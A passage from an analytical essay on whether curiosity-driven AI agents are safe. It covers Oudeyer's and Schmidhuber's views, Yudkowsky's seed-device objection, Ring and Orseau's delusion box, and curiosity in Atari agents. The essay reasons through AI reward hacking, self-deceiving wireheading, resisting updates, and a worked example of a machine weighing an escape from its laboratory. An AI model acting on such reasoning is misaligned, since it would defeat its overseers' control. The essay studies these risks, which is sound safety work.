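In *L’éveil des bébés robots*, a popular article from the same year, Oudeyer called the machines "baby robots" and described a version of the play-mat experiment in which they went on to exchange sounds with one another. Sébastien Forestier told Nouyrigat that curious robots explore in a way very close to that of children between six months and two years old. He also said his team was surprised that one robot was still interested in moving its own arm and hand after five hours. This surprise is harmless in a laboratory, but it shows that the people who write a curiosity reward may not foresee what it will lead a robot to explore.

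The interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021) describes a series of such models. One, with an artificial vocal tract, went through phases very similar to those in which infants learn to make speech sounds. Another discovered complex forms of tool use. But Oudeyer said of these mechanisms, "We are not sure it's actually working like this in humans". Among the group's surveys, *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) treats the child as a "sense-making organism", and *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how to build agents that generate their own goals.

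The group also turned its models of curiosity into software for schools. In the KidLearn project, a program chose a sequence of mathematics exercises to suit each child. Oudeyer told Vernet (2021), in *Mind of an AI*, that pupils with a wider range of abilities made more progress on average, and had higher intrinsic motivation, when the program chose their exercises than when a teaching expert did. He gave no figures in the interview. The title page of Oudeyer's *Intelligence artificielle, curiosité et éducation* lists him as scientific adviser to EvidenceB, an educational technology company. Such a program has little opportunity to hurt anyone, because it only chooses the next exercise.

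Oudeyer (2023), in *La curiosité*, the announcement of a public lecture in Paris, also suggested that machines that select their own goals could help scientists explore complex systems in biology or physics. A machine that selects its own biology experiments could do more harm than one that selects arithmetic exercises for a ten-year-old. Oudeyer calls both machines tools, and they may well be, but the word describes what people want from a machine, and the machine's curiosity reward would be the same if nobody had any use for its discoveries.

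Oudeyer also rejects the scale of intelligence that Schmidhuber uses in his predictions. He told Eppe that artificial general intelligence is "something that does not exist", because every kind of intelligence suits the environment in which it evolved. Ants cope with extreme climates that people couldn't, and from an ant's point of view human intelligence is not so good. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask when machines will overtake people in general. But a machine could be dangerous to people just by doing very well in the environment they depend on, even if it were worse than them at other things. Oudeyer wants AI researchers to study that environment, the changing world of language, culture and social life.

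### What they said about danger

The 2007 paper mentions danger only in its remark about error-seeking robots that run into walls. Oudeyer and colleagues did not discuss whether a robot that seeks learning progress could also be dangerous. They had little reason to, since their robot was on a play mat, but seeking learning progress does not make a robot safe. For example, a robot could break vases to get better at predicting how they break.

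Oudeyer has discussed risks to people elsewhere, in a debate with the biologist Georges Chapouthier published in *Les robots seront-ils aussi bêtes que nous ?* (Claeys and Trocquenet-Lopez, 2014). Chapouthier said that the machine serves man and not the reverse. Oudeyer was more worried. He called the ethical and legal questions crucial for robots that assist people, since such machines must respect the people they accompany as human beings. He also complained that anybody could buy a drone in a toy shop and film the neighbours through their window, and that technology was well ahead of the law. He was talking about robots in general, not specifically curious ones.

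In October 2017, Nouyrigat asked whether machines that learn by trial and error and explore everything might become a danger to people. Oudeyer replied that his team was starting to work on this question, but didn't say what the work consisted of. Someone who thought that curious machines needed no control would have had no reason to begin it. His answer also suggests that the work was at an early stage ten years after the group published the Playground Experiment. In the same article, Oudeyer said that the curiosity of these systems has to be organised, without being too specific. He may have meant only that machines learn faster when their curiosity is organised, but even so, he was not recommending that people leave it alone.

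Varun Raj Kompella answered Nouyrigat's question with a plain yes. His remedy was to limit the environment rather than the curiosity, which he compared to bringing up a child. Nobody would leave a pistol in a baby's hands, he said, because the baby might pull the trigger out of pure curiosity and hurt someone.

In 2021 Oudeyer proposed a different remedy. He told Vernet that human exploration is not necessarily the best model for a machine, and that other curiosity mechanisms would suit robots exploring Mars or the ocean floor, if only to prevent dangerous choices as far as possible. There are no people on Mars, so he was probably thinking mainly of danger to the robot. His remark still shows a limit of Kompella's advice. Engineers can't remove the hazards from a place like Mars the way parents can lock away a pistol, so they have to change what the robot finds interesting.

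Clément Moulin-Frier, another member of Oudeyer's team, raised the subject of danger unprompted in Désassemblons le numérique's *Des machines curieuses pour des humains curieux*. He said that a baby left alone in a room will explore it and may do dangerous things, such as putting its fingers in an electric socket, often against the wishes of adults. He used the example to explain why his team gives machines the same drive. He hypothesises that curiosity evolved because it helped our ancestors adapt quickly to changing surroundings, and that this benefit outweighed the risks. If so, curiosity helped the species even though it harmed some children. The owner of a curious robot might not accept a similar trade-off if the neighbours could be harmed.

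Kompella proposes a form of control, and Oudeyer treats the danger as something for engineers to work on. None of these statements is a claim that control is unnecessary.

### Is raising a curious AI like raising a child?

Like Kompella, Schmidhuber compared AI with a child. When The Hindu asked him whether AI could learn ethics, he gave the example of the child who burns ants and said that children come to adopt our values by exploring the world and being punished for things like this. The comparison is appealing because most children grow up without seriously harming anyone, even though parents cannot read a child's mind or list everything the child must never do.

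In Kompella's version of the comparison with children, an adult takes away the gun, and in Schmidhuber's an adult punishes the child. The comparison therefore doesn't support doing without control. It can support the hope that ordinary supervision early in life is enough, but that hope depends on several facts about children that might not hold for machines.

Oudeyer pointed out to Eppe that infants who understand very little language can already guess what other people are trying to do, and spontaneously offer to help them. He called these abilities incredible and said very few AI researchers were trying to reproduce the social reasoning that infants have before they speak. So a parent who punishes a child for burning ants is teaching someone who already cares about others and usually wants their parents' approval.

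A purely curious agent has no such starting point. Its reward contains no term for punishment, so a scolding is one more sound to predict, and the agent may find the first few interesting. Its owners could take away things it might learn from, and an agent that plans ahead would want to avoid that, but it could do so either by leaving the ants alone or by not getting caught.

Adding a penalty to the reward helps but leaves the same loophole. Suppose that burning ants earns the agent 0.3 in curiosity reward and that being punished subtracts 1. If the agent expects its owners to catch it one time in five, the expected punishment is 0.2, and it burns the ants. If it expects them to catch it half the time, the expected punishment is 0.5, and it stops. The owners therefore have to keep watching, whereas a child who has come to feel sorry for the ants will leave them alone even when nobody is there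 to see.

Designers could try to build in social motives from the start. Oudeyer told Claeys and Trocquenet-Lopez that researchers were already giving machines drives to find food, keep their bodies intact and seek social contact, and were adding the pleasure of learning. But a drive to seek contact with others is different from concern for their welfare.

Curiosity alone might produce some interest in people. *Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) used a robot that sought learning progress to investigate the hypothesis that children discover communication through exploration and play. In their 2007 paper, Oudeyer and colleagues sketched how the same drive could explain a baby's changing interests. From about two to four months, the baby attends closely to people, whose games and turn-taking have become a good source of learning progress. From about five months, its attention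 shifts to objects. A baby with no other motive would find its parents less and less interesting as it learned to predict them, and Schmidhuber forecasts a similar loss of interest in people for superintelligent AIs. Real babies stay attached to their parents after the novelty has worn off, which supports the researchers' view that children have other drives as well.

Parents are also much stronger than small children and know far more about the world, so they can recognize the danger of a socket before a baby notices it and lift the baby away. But they can't easily decide what a baby will find interesting. Oudeyer and colleagues observed that it is extremely difficult to get an infant to play with a toy an adult has chosen when other things are within reach, and that infants often prefer keys or magazines. Parents keep a baby safe mainly by putting dangerous things out of reach, which works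 because the baby can't pick locks or persuade someone else to open a cupboard.

Kompella's advice is sound for machines that are weaker than their keepers, and for dangers the keepers know about. It would have worked for the AIBO, which could not leave the mat. It works less well for a machine that can find ways around a barrier, or that discovers a hazard before anyone else does. Schmidhuber acknowledged a version of this problem in the same answer to The Hindu. He said that nobody can prove or predict that children will always do the right thing, "especially if they are smarter than the parents". He gave the example of Einstein, whose parents could not have foreseen his discoveries, some of which people can use for evil purposes. He called this "a known problem", but recognising it does not solve it. Einstein also lived among neighbours, colleagues and police who were about as strong as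 he was, which would not be true of a machine stronger than its keepers.

Children also grow slowly. They can reach low cupboards long before high ones, and by the time they are strong enough to overpower an adult, usually in their teens, their parents have had thousands of chances to correct them over minor offences. A robot's body can cause a similar delay. At one movement per second, the AIBO would have needed almost 35 days to collect three million experiences.

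Software isn't slowed by a physical body, and the researchers themselves moved to a simulation because the real robot was too slow. A program might go from harmless to dangerous between inspections. Schmidhuber has less reason than most to rely on a long period of development, since he thought an AI might become superhuman within hours or days.

Engineers do have substantial advantages over parents. They can switch a machine off overnight, restore the previous day's copy if something goes wrong, and let it make its first mistakes in a simulation. They can also train the same machine 200 times and keep the best version. A developer who used all of these advantages might supervise a machine that is still learning better than most people supervise their children.

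But the 200 simulated AIBOs also developed differently, even though they all had the same program and the same toys. About a fifth never reached a period of frequent successful hits. One robot's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that another trained the same way will behave well, and engineers would have to test the particular robot they meant to release. They could copy that robot instead of training another, but every copy would share any fault they had missed. If the copies kept learning after their release, each would develop a little differently, so the engineers would have to keep testing them.

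## What would a machine that maximises compression progress do?

A curious machine would need less supervision if pursuing its reward with great skill led it to do things people value. Schmidhuber has argued that compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves when it re-encodes its history with a better model, would motivate science and art. In 2009 a member of his audience described a much easier way to earn the same reward.

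### The exchange in New York

On 3 October 2009 Schmidhuber spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. According to The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, he described science and art as both finding ways to compress more, and mentioned an artist who could capture President Obama's face in five lines.

The blogger doubted that compression explains creativity. He wrote that people enjoy a Jackson Pollock painting for itself, not for any simple equations that might lie behind it. If he is right, a machine that maximised compression progress could produce much that people would not recognise as art.

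In his paper on compression progress, Schmidhuber called science and art by-products of the drive to maximise it. A physicist designs experiments whose results follow a law that nobody knows yet. An artist combines familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts do separately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the conference, raised his objection in the question session. He retold it at Stanford in 2016, in a talk published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He agreed that science helps an agent compress what it observes, but said the agent would gain far more compression by building something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. An encrypted stream would look like noise until the agent got the key, when it might turn out to be the digit 1 repeated many times.

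*Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a simpler version. It involves devices that each produce complicated data from a short "seed" and then reveal the seed. By surrounding itself with such devices, an agent could find simple explanations thousands or millions of times more often than by talking to people.

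More broadly, Yudkowsky argues that when people ask what would maximise some quantity, they tend to search among things they already like. Schmidhuber gave reasons to think that scientists and artists make compression progress, but no reason to think that nothing else makes more. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site offers an example from biology. In the late 1970s Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some ate larvae, but they did not learn to eat less. The experiment shows that a search can reach its target in ways nobody would have chosen, but it is not evidence about compression in particular.

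In 2011 Yudkowsky published *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* in conference proceedings that Schmidhuber co-edited. The abstract criticises the habit of proposing a simple design that is supposed to make AI friendly. The paper cites Schmidhuber's Gödel machines but none of his work on compression, so the talk and the website are better sources for the objection. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce human values to compression as a cautionary example.

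Yudkowsky remembers Schmidhuber offering the "one true utility function", the only goal an AI would need. The live report mentions no such proposal, and Schmidhuber was more modest in the paper. He wrote that many systems have to solve problems set from outside as well as satisfy their curiosity, and he twice set aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". But adding an external reward would not necessarily stop an agent from building the devices. If a teacher gives one point for a completed task and a device gives a million points for saved bits, an agent that maximises the sum will build devices.

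### A million bits from a short seed

A pseudo-random generator is a short program that turns a seed into a long stream of random-looking bits. The same seed always gives the same stream. Suppose a device tosses a coin 256 times to draw a seed, keeps the seed hidden, sends the agent a million bits from the generator, and then displays the seed. The device has to draw the seed because an agent that chose it could predict the stream.

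Until the device displays the seed, the agent finds no pattern and stores the stream as it is, in 1,000,000 bits. The seed takes another 256 bits, so the old model needs 1,000,256 bits for everything the agent has seen. Suppose the generator is a 2,000-bit program. A new model that contains the generator can replace the stream with the seed, and needs 2,000 + 256 = 2,256 bits. The agent has saved 998,000 bits.

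A second device of the same kind appears to be worth slightly more, because the agent already has the generator. The old model again needs 1,000,256 bits to encode the new stream and its seed, and the new model adds only 256, so the saving is exactly a million bits.

Hardly anything could give more reward for the same amount of data, since an agent cannot save more bits than it has received, and here it saves 99.97% of them. Scientific data rarely allow savings this large, because they contain measurement noise that no theory can remove and regularities that the agent already knows. If the formula does give this reward, Yudkowsky is right that science and art are poor ways to get it.

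### Does the formula pay for a revealed seed?

Like Schmidhuber's formula, the calculation above scores the old and new models on the same history. But it also assumes that the old model cannot use the seed, and whether that is true depends on what counts as the model.

If the model is a neural network that predicts the stream bit by bit, the old network does not contain the seed, so its predictions are no better than chance. The new network has the seed stored in its parameters and predicts every bit correctly, so the agent earns the full reward from every device. The agent also earns the full reward if the model is a complete program that reproduces the history, which is how Schmidhuber defines compression in his appendix. In that case, the new program stores the seed in place of the stream's digits, which the old program stored in full.

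The result changes if the model is a general compression method, like the software that makes a zip file, and reads the whole history before encoding it. After the first device, this method includes the generator and a rule for trying any seed it comes across. When the second device displays its seed, the old model can already use it. The old and new models both need 256 bits, so the agent gets no reward. The formula rewards better models, and the stored record has shrunk by almost a million bits only because new data arrived.

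| Case | Old model | New model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First device, generator unknown | 1,000,256 bits | 2,256 bits | 998,000 |
| Later device, seed counts as part of the new model | 1,000,256 bits | 256 bits | 1,000,000 |
| Later device, old model can already use a seed | 256 bits | 256 bits | 0 |

The last row fits Schmidhuber's purpose best. He wanted to reward learning, and a machine that decodes its thousandth stream with its thousandth seed has learned nothing it can use elsewhere. An agent that designed the devices might not earn even the first reward, since its model could already contain the generator. Yudkowsky's objection therefore succeeds against the definition in Schmidhuber's appendix, but a designer could avoid this form of the objection by choosing a different definition.

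Neither of Yudkowsky's accounts includes an answer from Schmidhuber, and The New Atlantis's report ends before the questions. Schmidhuber's recent work seems to make revealed seeds valuable again. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) consider an agent that has stored its past in compressed form and then observes something new. They ask how much shorter a joint description of the new object and the stored past becomes as the agent spends more computing time on it. They consider the object most interesting when it and the stored past help to explain each other. A seed that explains a million stored bits fits this description very well.

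They also prove, within their mathematical framework, that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. An agent that relied on this rule alone would soon lose interest in a stream it could not compress, but an agent that had built the device would know a seed was coming and have a reason to wait.

An agent could also try to earn reward by damaging its model and then relearning what it had lost. Schmidhuber's simplest formula, old length minus new length, prevents this because the agent loses as much reward from the damage as it gains from relearning. His informal description mentions only a reward for improvements, so an agent built to follow it literally would gain reward by forgetting and relearning.

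### Limits on computing power

The seed trick works only because the agent has limited computing power. An ideal compressor would find the shortest program for any data, so it would work out the seed from the stream itself and gain no further compression when the device displayed it. But there is no general way to find the shortest program, and even trying every 256-bit seed would take far too long. There are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, so a machine that tested a billion billion per second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Even a superintelligent machine would have this limitation, and Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about observers with limited computing power.

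The variant of his formula that counts running time offers little protection, because it adds only the logarithm of that time. If the generator takes 100 steps to produce each bit, while copying a stored bit takes one step, the slower method adds log₂ 100, or less than 7 bits, so the agent still saves almost a million bits.

Limits on the agent's senses matter more. Schmidhuber estimated that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input arriving at about 100,000 bits per second. An agent with the same input rate would need ten seconds to read one device's stream, however many devices it had built. This limit slows reward, but it applies equally to an agent that learns from music or physics.

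### Could it keep inventing new puzzles?

An agent that earned nothing from familiar devices could try to build unfamiliar ones. Having each device choose a generator at random and reveal that too would not be enough, because the agent could treat the generator as part of a longer seed. Once the agent's model includes a rule for running any short program it receives and comparing the output with earlier data, it can use every answer a device reveals, so none of those answers improves the model.

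Puzzles that the agent has to solve by itself are more promising. Suppose a device draws a seed of only 30 bits and never reveals it. There are about a billion possible seeds, so a machine that tests a billion per second will find the right one in about a second. Schmidhuber separates the model from the learning algorithm that looks for better models, so a seed found by the learning algorithm counts as an improvement, and the agent gets a reward of almost a million bits for a second's work.

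The designer could prevent this by building the search into the model, so that the old model also finds the seed. The agent would then need puzzles that teach it a new method. Mathematics may well contain endlessly many, but nobody knows whether the agent could keep finding them with little computation.

New puzzles therefore only partly repair the objection. They do not guarantee the easy, unlimited reward that Yudkowsky described, and an agent working on hard puzzles would be doing something much closer to science than decoding streams with keys. Schmidhuber might be pleased with this. But the agent could do this kind of science without people, which is enough to defeat the hope that a curious AI would keep them around.

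Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe their ideal system in similar terms. It learns from its data, uses what it has learned to create new data and problems, and then learns from those. They write that this cycle must be fully autonomous, without people to filter the data or design the lessons. Their slides for a companion paper, *Position*, also show a system that generates its own problems and picks the interesting ones by expected compression progress.

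They also note that what helps a person learn may not help a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge. This makes it harder to predict that a drive for compression progress would lead a machine to anything like human art. People do have an advantage as a source of data because they already exist, while the agent would have to design its own puzzles. This could matter at first, but less as the agent got better at designing them.

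### An agent that gains nothing by deceiving itself

Yudkowsky's agent builds devices in the outside world, but an agent might also tamper with its own sensors. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, gives a theoretical result about such tampering that favours curiosity. The paper appeared in the same 2011 proceedings as Yudkowsky's. Ring worked at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory.

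They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives simpler environments more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody could build it, because it needs unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau gave agents of this type a "delusion box", which can change what the agent observes:

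oₜ = d(aₜ, oᵉₜ)

Here oᵉₜ is what the real environment sends at time t, oₜ is what the agent receives, and aₜ is its action. The agent writes the program d as part of that action. At first the program passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can later rewrite it to show itself anything, just as a real robot might reprogram its camera.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ mainly in what they try to maximise. Three of them use the box to cheat:

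- The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it makes the box show the maximum reward at every step. It does this once it is sufficiently confident that it has a box. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without cheating, on a scale from 0 to 1, a probability of two-thirds is enough.
- The goal-seeking agent has succeeded when its observations match a certain pattern, so it makes the box produce the pattern.
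- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict and stops seeing the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total weight of all the environments that are still consistent with its history h. The smaller this weight becomes, the more the agent has learned.

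Suppose that eight environments are equally likely, that each contains a delusion box, and that each observation made without the box rules out half of the remaining environments. After three such observations, one environment is left and the total weight has fallen from 1 to 1/8. If the agent instead uses the box to show itself a sequence of its own, all eight environments predict that sequence, so seeing it rules out none of them and the total weight stays at 1. The agent learns nothing about the world, however complicated the sequence is, because it wrote the program that produced it.

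Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they had not rigorously proved all of them. They argued that a knowledge-seeking agent with full knowledge of its environment would not consistently use the delusion box, and they expected one that is still learning to behave similarly. This is a good reason to think that curiosity resists one kind of self-deception, but it does not prove that every curious machine would resist it.

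*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends another protection besides curiosity, which is to calculate an agent's utility from its model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. An agent that wants a clean room would then gain nothing by showing itself a picture of one, because its model would still contain the dirty room. This works only if the model is accurate. The paper gives the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

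### Random environments

The theory behind Ring and Orseau's agent assumes that every environment is deterministic, so the agent treats a series of coin tosses as a long, complicated pattern. Each toss rules out half of the patterns that remain, which increases the agent's utility, so it could watch coin tosses forever. The noisy-TV problem can therefore also affect an agent with unlimited computing power.

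In 2013, Orseau and colleagues introduced a different knowledge-seeking agent for random environments. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the older kind entropy-seeking, because it looks for observations it considers improbable, and the newer kind information-seeking. The information-seeking agent maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two definitions are equivalent if every possible environment is deterministic. If some are random, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent.

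An entropy-seeking agent and an information-seeking agent would choose differently between two coins. The first coin is known to be fair. The second is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, so it comes up heads with probability 3/4. A toss of the first coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a toss of the second has 0.81 bits, so the entropy-seeking agent tosses the first, although it has nothing to learn about that coin. A toss of the second coin gives an expected 0.31 bits of information about which kind of coin it is, so the information-seeking agent tosses the second. Its reward from further tosses shrinks as it becomes sure of the answer.

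Yudkowsky's devices also lose most of their value under this definition. An information-seeking agent that knows how a device works would regard the hidden seed as 256 more coin tosses, which tell it almost nothing new about the laws of its world. But like AIXI, the ideal agent needs unlimited computing power. A real machine would have to approximate it, and might mistake decoding a stream for learning about the world.

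### Why the result does not protect people

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited" for building general AI, because it behaves as its designers intended, which here means that it gathers knowledge. Their model contains an agent and an environment but does not represent people or harm to them, so it cannot show that the agent would avoid harming people.

Suppose the agent is trying to learn how a town works. Watching the town for a year would leave it with a quarter of its hypotheses, while cutting off the water supply and recording what happens would leave it with an eighth. Its utility is −1/4 if it watches and −1/8 if it cuts off the water, so it cuts off the water. It would skip the experiment only if the damage would make it lose more knowledge than it gained, or if it could learn just as much in another way.

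How far ahead the agent looks also matters. At each step, Ring and Orseau's agent considers only how much it will know a fixed number of steps later. If that number is small, the agent may destroy something that would have taught it far more in the long run. A larger number would protect people for longer, but only while they stay interesting to the agent, as with Schmidhuber's AIs.

An agent that cannot deceive itself might be harder to live with in one respect. The owners of a reward-seeking machine could give it a constant supply of maximum reward, and it might then leave most of the world alone, although it would have a reason to defend the supply. This would not work on a knowledge-seeking machine, which can achieve its goal only by continuing to investigate the real world.

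## Do curious agents protect themselves, take risks or seek power?

A curious machine cannot learn once it is switched off, so it may have a reason to keep itself running. For similar reasons, it may also gather resources and try to leave places where it has nothing left to learn. The strength of these reasons depends on how much weight the machine gives curiosity relative to its other goals, and on how far ahead it plans.

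### Why discovery requires survival and resources

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. His examples of final goals included counting grains of sand and calculating the decimals of pi, but the argument applies equally to the goal of discovery. An agent whose goal extends into the future will usually achieve more of it if the agent continues to exist and can work towards it.

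Bostrom thought that, for software, keeping the same goal could matter more than keeping a particular copy running. A curious program that had copied itself elsewhere might let its owners delete the original but resist an update that made it less curious, because the updated program would discover less.

Bostrom also expected agents to acquire resources far beyond their immediate needs. An agent that could build a self-copying spacecraft would need to launch only one to start settling much of the reachable universe, so even a small benefit would justify the launch. A new planet would give a curious agent both material for instruments and something new to study.

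Curiosity also removes a limit on how much an agent wants to know. Bostrom pointed out that in the standard model of decision-making, information is worthless if it will never affect a decision. A program that manages a warehouse has no use for the chemistry of Saturn's moons, but an agent that values discovery for its own sake would still want to learn about it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) classes many of these instrumental goals, including self-preservation, as power-seeking. Even machines without a curiosity reward may have a reason to investigate people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists knowledge of the environment, and of the humans in it, as useful for almost any goal.

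Bostrom listed "scientific curiosity" with benevolence and humility among the values that people associate with wisdom, and warned that a superintelligence need not have any of them. He did not single out curiosity as a danger, but he warned against relying on instrumental reasons to keep an agent cooperative, because its behaviour could change as soon as cooperation stopped being useful. An AI that spares people only because they are interesting has an instrumental reason of this kind.

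Boredom can make the problem worse over time. Suppose that a curious machine could still earn 100 units of learning progress in its laboratory and 1,000 outside, and that its owners will switch it off for good if they catch it trying to leave. An escape attempt is worth the risk if the chance of success is above 10%. Once the machine has only 10 units left to earn in the laboratory, a chance above 1% is enough. Good behaviour early on would therefore be poor evidence of how the machine will behave later, even if its reward formula stays the same.

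A curious machine's owners could keep bringing it new material, but it would then depend on them. This is a problem for a design that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed in 2022. A fixed module at the centre of the design measures the machine's discomfort, roughly as pain and hunger do in animals. LeCun suggested that the module could also reward new situations, so that the machine would learn about the world from a wide variety of them.

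One objection to this design is that the machine may expect people to run out of interesting things to offer it. It would then have a motive to secure its own supply, so that it never had to ask permission. Removing the curiosity drive may be impractical, because the machine may need it to learn well. Removing the drive would not solve the problem either, since a machine built to design better solar cells also has reasons to gain power.

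Treating the machine well might not be enough either, since a machine driven by curiosity alone would cooperate only while doing so taught it something new. LeCun proposed social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant, but he described them in only a few phrases. Nobody yet knows how to program a concern for people that would reliably outweigh a machine's other drives.

### Weak, capped or temporary curiosity

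These arguments are strongest for an agent that plans far ahead and values discovery above everything else. Engineers often build much milder agents, which receive a small curiosity reward in addition to the reward for a task.

Suppose the machine in the laboratory also has a job there that is worth 50 units and that it would lose by leaving, and its designers give each unit of learning progress a weight of only 0.01. The 1,000 units of learning progress outside are then worth 10. If the laboratory still has 100 units to offer, staying is worth 51, so the machine stays even if it is certain it could escape. This defence fails if the machine could do its job better outside, because the job itself would then give it a reason to leave.

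Designers could instead limit the total reward for curiosity. Bostrom illustrated a problem with limited goals using an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. A machine that only had to explain a fixed collection of data could likewise keep checking its explanation. But Bostrom's agent continues only if there is no penalty for using more resources and it has nothing better to do. A small penalty might be enough to stop it, provided the designers can measure what it uses.

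The curiosity reward can also be temporary. Engineers use it to adjust the agent's neural network during training, and they can remove it before they release the agent. The agent's behaviour then depends on the habits it has learned. If new things always brought a reward in training, it may go on looking for them, and if it had to stay alive to find them, it may also go on protecting itself. Engineers would have to test the finished agent to find out.

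All this reasoning is about machines that understand their situation and plan accordingly. Much simpler agents can learn to protect themselves by trial and error, and some had done so in video games by 2018.

### Games in which dying is boring

For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a team from OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The team hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the player is supposed to do. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets one point for every moment it stays alive will learn to play well without any curiosity.

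The curious agents still learned to avoid dying. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick. As the gaps multiply, the ball's path becomes harder to predict and the agent's reward rises. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times. The researchers explained that such an agent treats dying like any other event and learns to avoid it only if dying leads somewhere dull.

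Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an agent's prediction error averages 0.5 per step on a half-broken wall and 0.05 on a fresh one, and that it needs 100 steps to get back to where it was. It then loses 100 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 45 units of reward by dying. If the game showed something new after each death, dying could instead increase its reward, and the agent would learn to die as often as possible.

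Curiosity also made the agents fairly good players. They outscored an agent that acted at random in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how their networks encoded the screen, but did worse than random play in a few. In Super Mario Bros., the agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game running at once, and it reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The researchers suggested that designers arrange their games so that players who look for new things also make progress. Nobody has arranged the world outside games to make looking for new things the right thing to do.

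When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they reached a limit in the software running the game. The background began to change colour at random and the paddles stopped responding. There is no sign that the agents were trying to cause this, but they played for longer than the program's makers had prepared for.

The team also tested the noisy-TV problem in a maze of nine rooms with a reward at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and let the agent change the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still reached the reward consistently after long enough training.

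### Dancing with skulls

Two months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) measured how much noise can lower an agent's score in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps in search of keys and treasure. In their version, the game sometimes repeated the player's last move at random. One agent earned reward both for points and for errors in predicting what it would see next. It ended up pacing between two rooms because it could never predict whether one more step would take it through the door.

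Their own method, random network distillation, uses a different prediction task. One neural network, with random settings that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the curiosity reward. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar. Since the first network always gives the same numbers for the same screen, the agent gets no extra reward just because the next screen is random.

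Burda and colleagues reported these average final scores:

| Game | No curiosity | Error in predicting what comes next | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the badly chosen curiosity reward did much worse than the agent without one. In Venture, the agent scored nothing without that same reward and beat the average human with it.

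Once an agent trained with the new method had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls". They thought the agent might do it because dangerous situations are hard to get into, so it had seen fewer of them than safe ones. Their record of one game fits this explanation, since the jumps in curiosity reward included four when the agent lost a life and eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy.

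How they counted rewards may also have contributed. In their main experiments, the agent's expected points stopped at the end of a game, but its expected curiosity reward carried on into the next one. An agent with no more points to collect would therefore lose little by dying except the time it took to get back.

Burda and colleagues chose this arrangement deliberately, and explained it with a player called Alice who is trying a tricky move to reach a secret room. If she fails, she has to replay familiar parts of the game. Suppose she loses 45 units of interest by doing so, as in the Breakout example, the room is worth 200, and she has a one in five chance of reaching it. Her expected gain is 40 and her expected loss is 36, so she tries. If dying were final and she lost 1,000 units of later discoveries, her expected loss would be 800 and she would not try. The same curiosity can therefore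 make an agent cautious or reckless, depending on what happens after it dies.

This limits what we can learn from the games about machines in the real world, where there is often no restart. A robot that understood this and planned ahead would be more careful with itself than the agent in Montezuma's Revenge. But it would have no similar reason to be careful with other people's property, since wrecking a stranger's car would not necessarily reduce what the robot can learn later. A robot that had practised in simulations where it could always restart might also have learned to give danger little weight.

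The games also leave out most of what Bostrom was concerned about. The agents had no resources to gather outside the game and could not stop the researchers from ending the experiment. The results are therefore evidence that curiosity can produce self-protection and risk-taking, but not evidence for or against the claim that it leads to power-seeking.

### A theorem about trying everything

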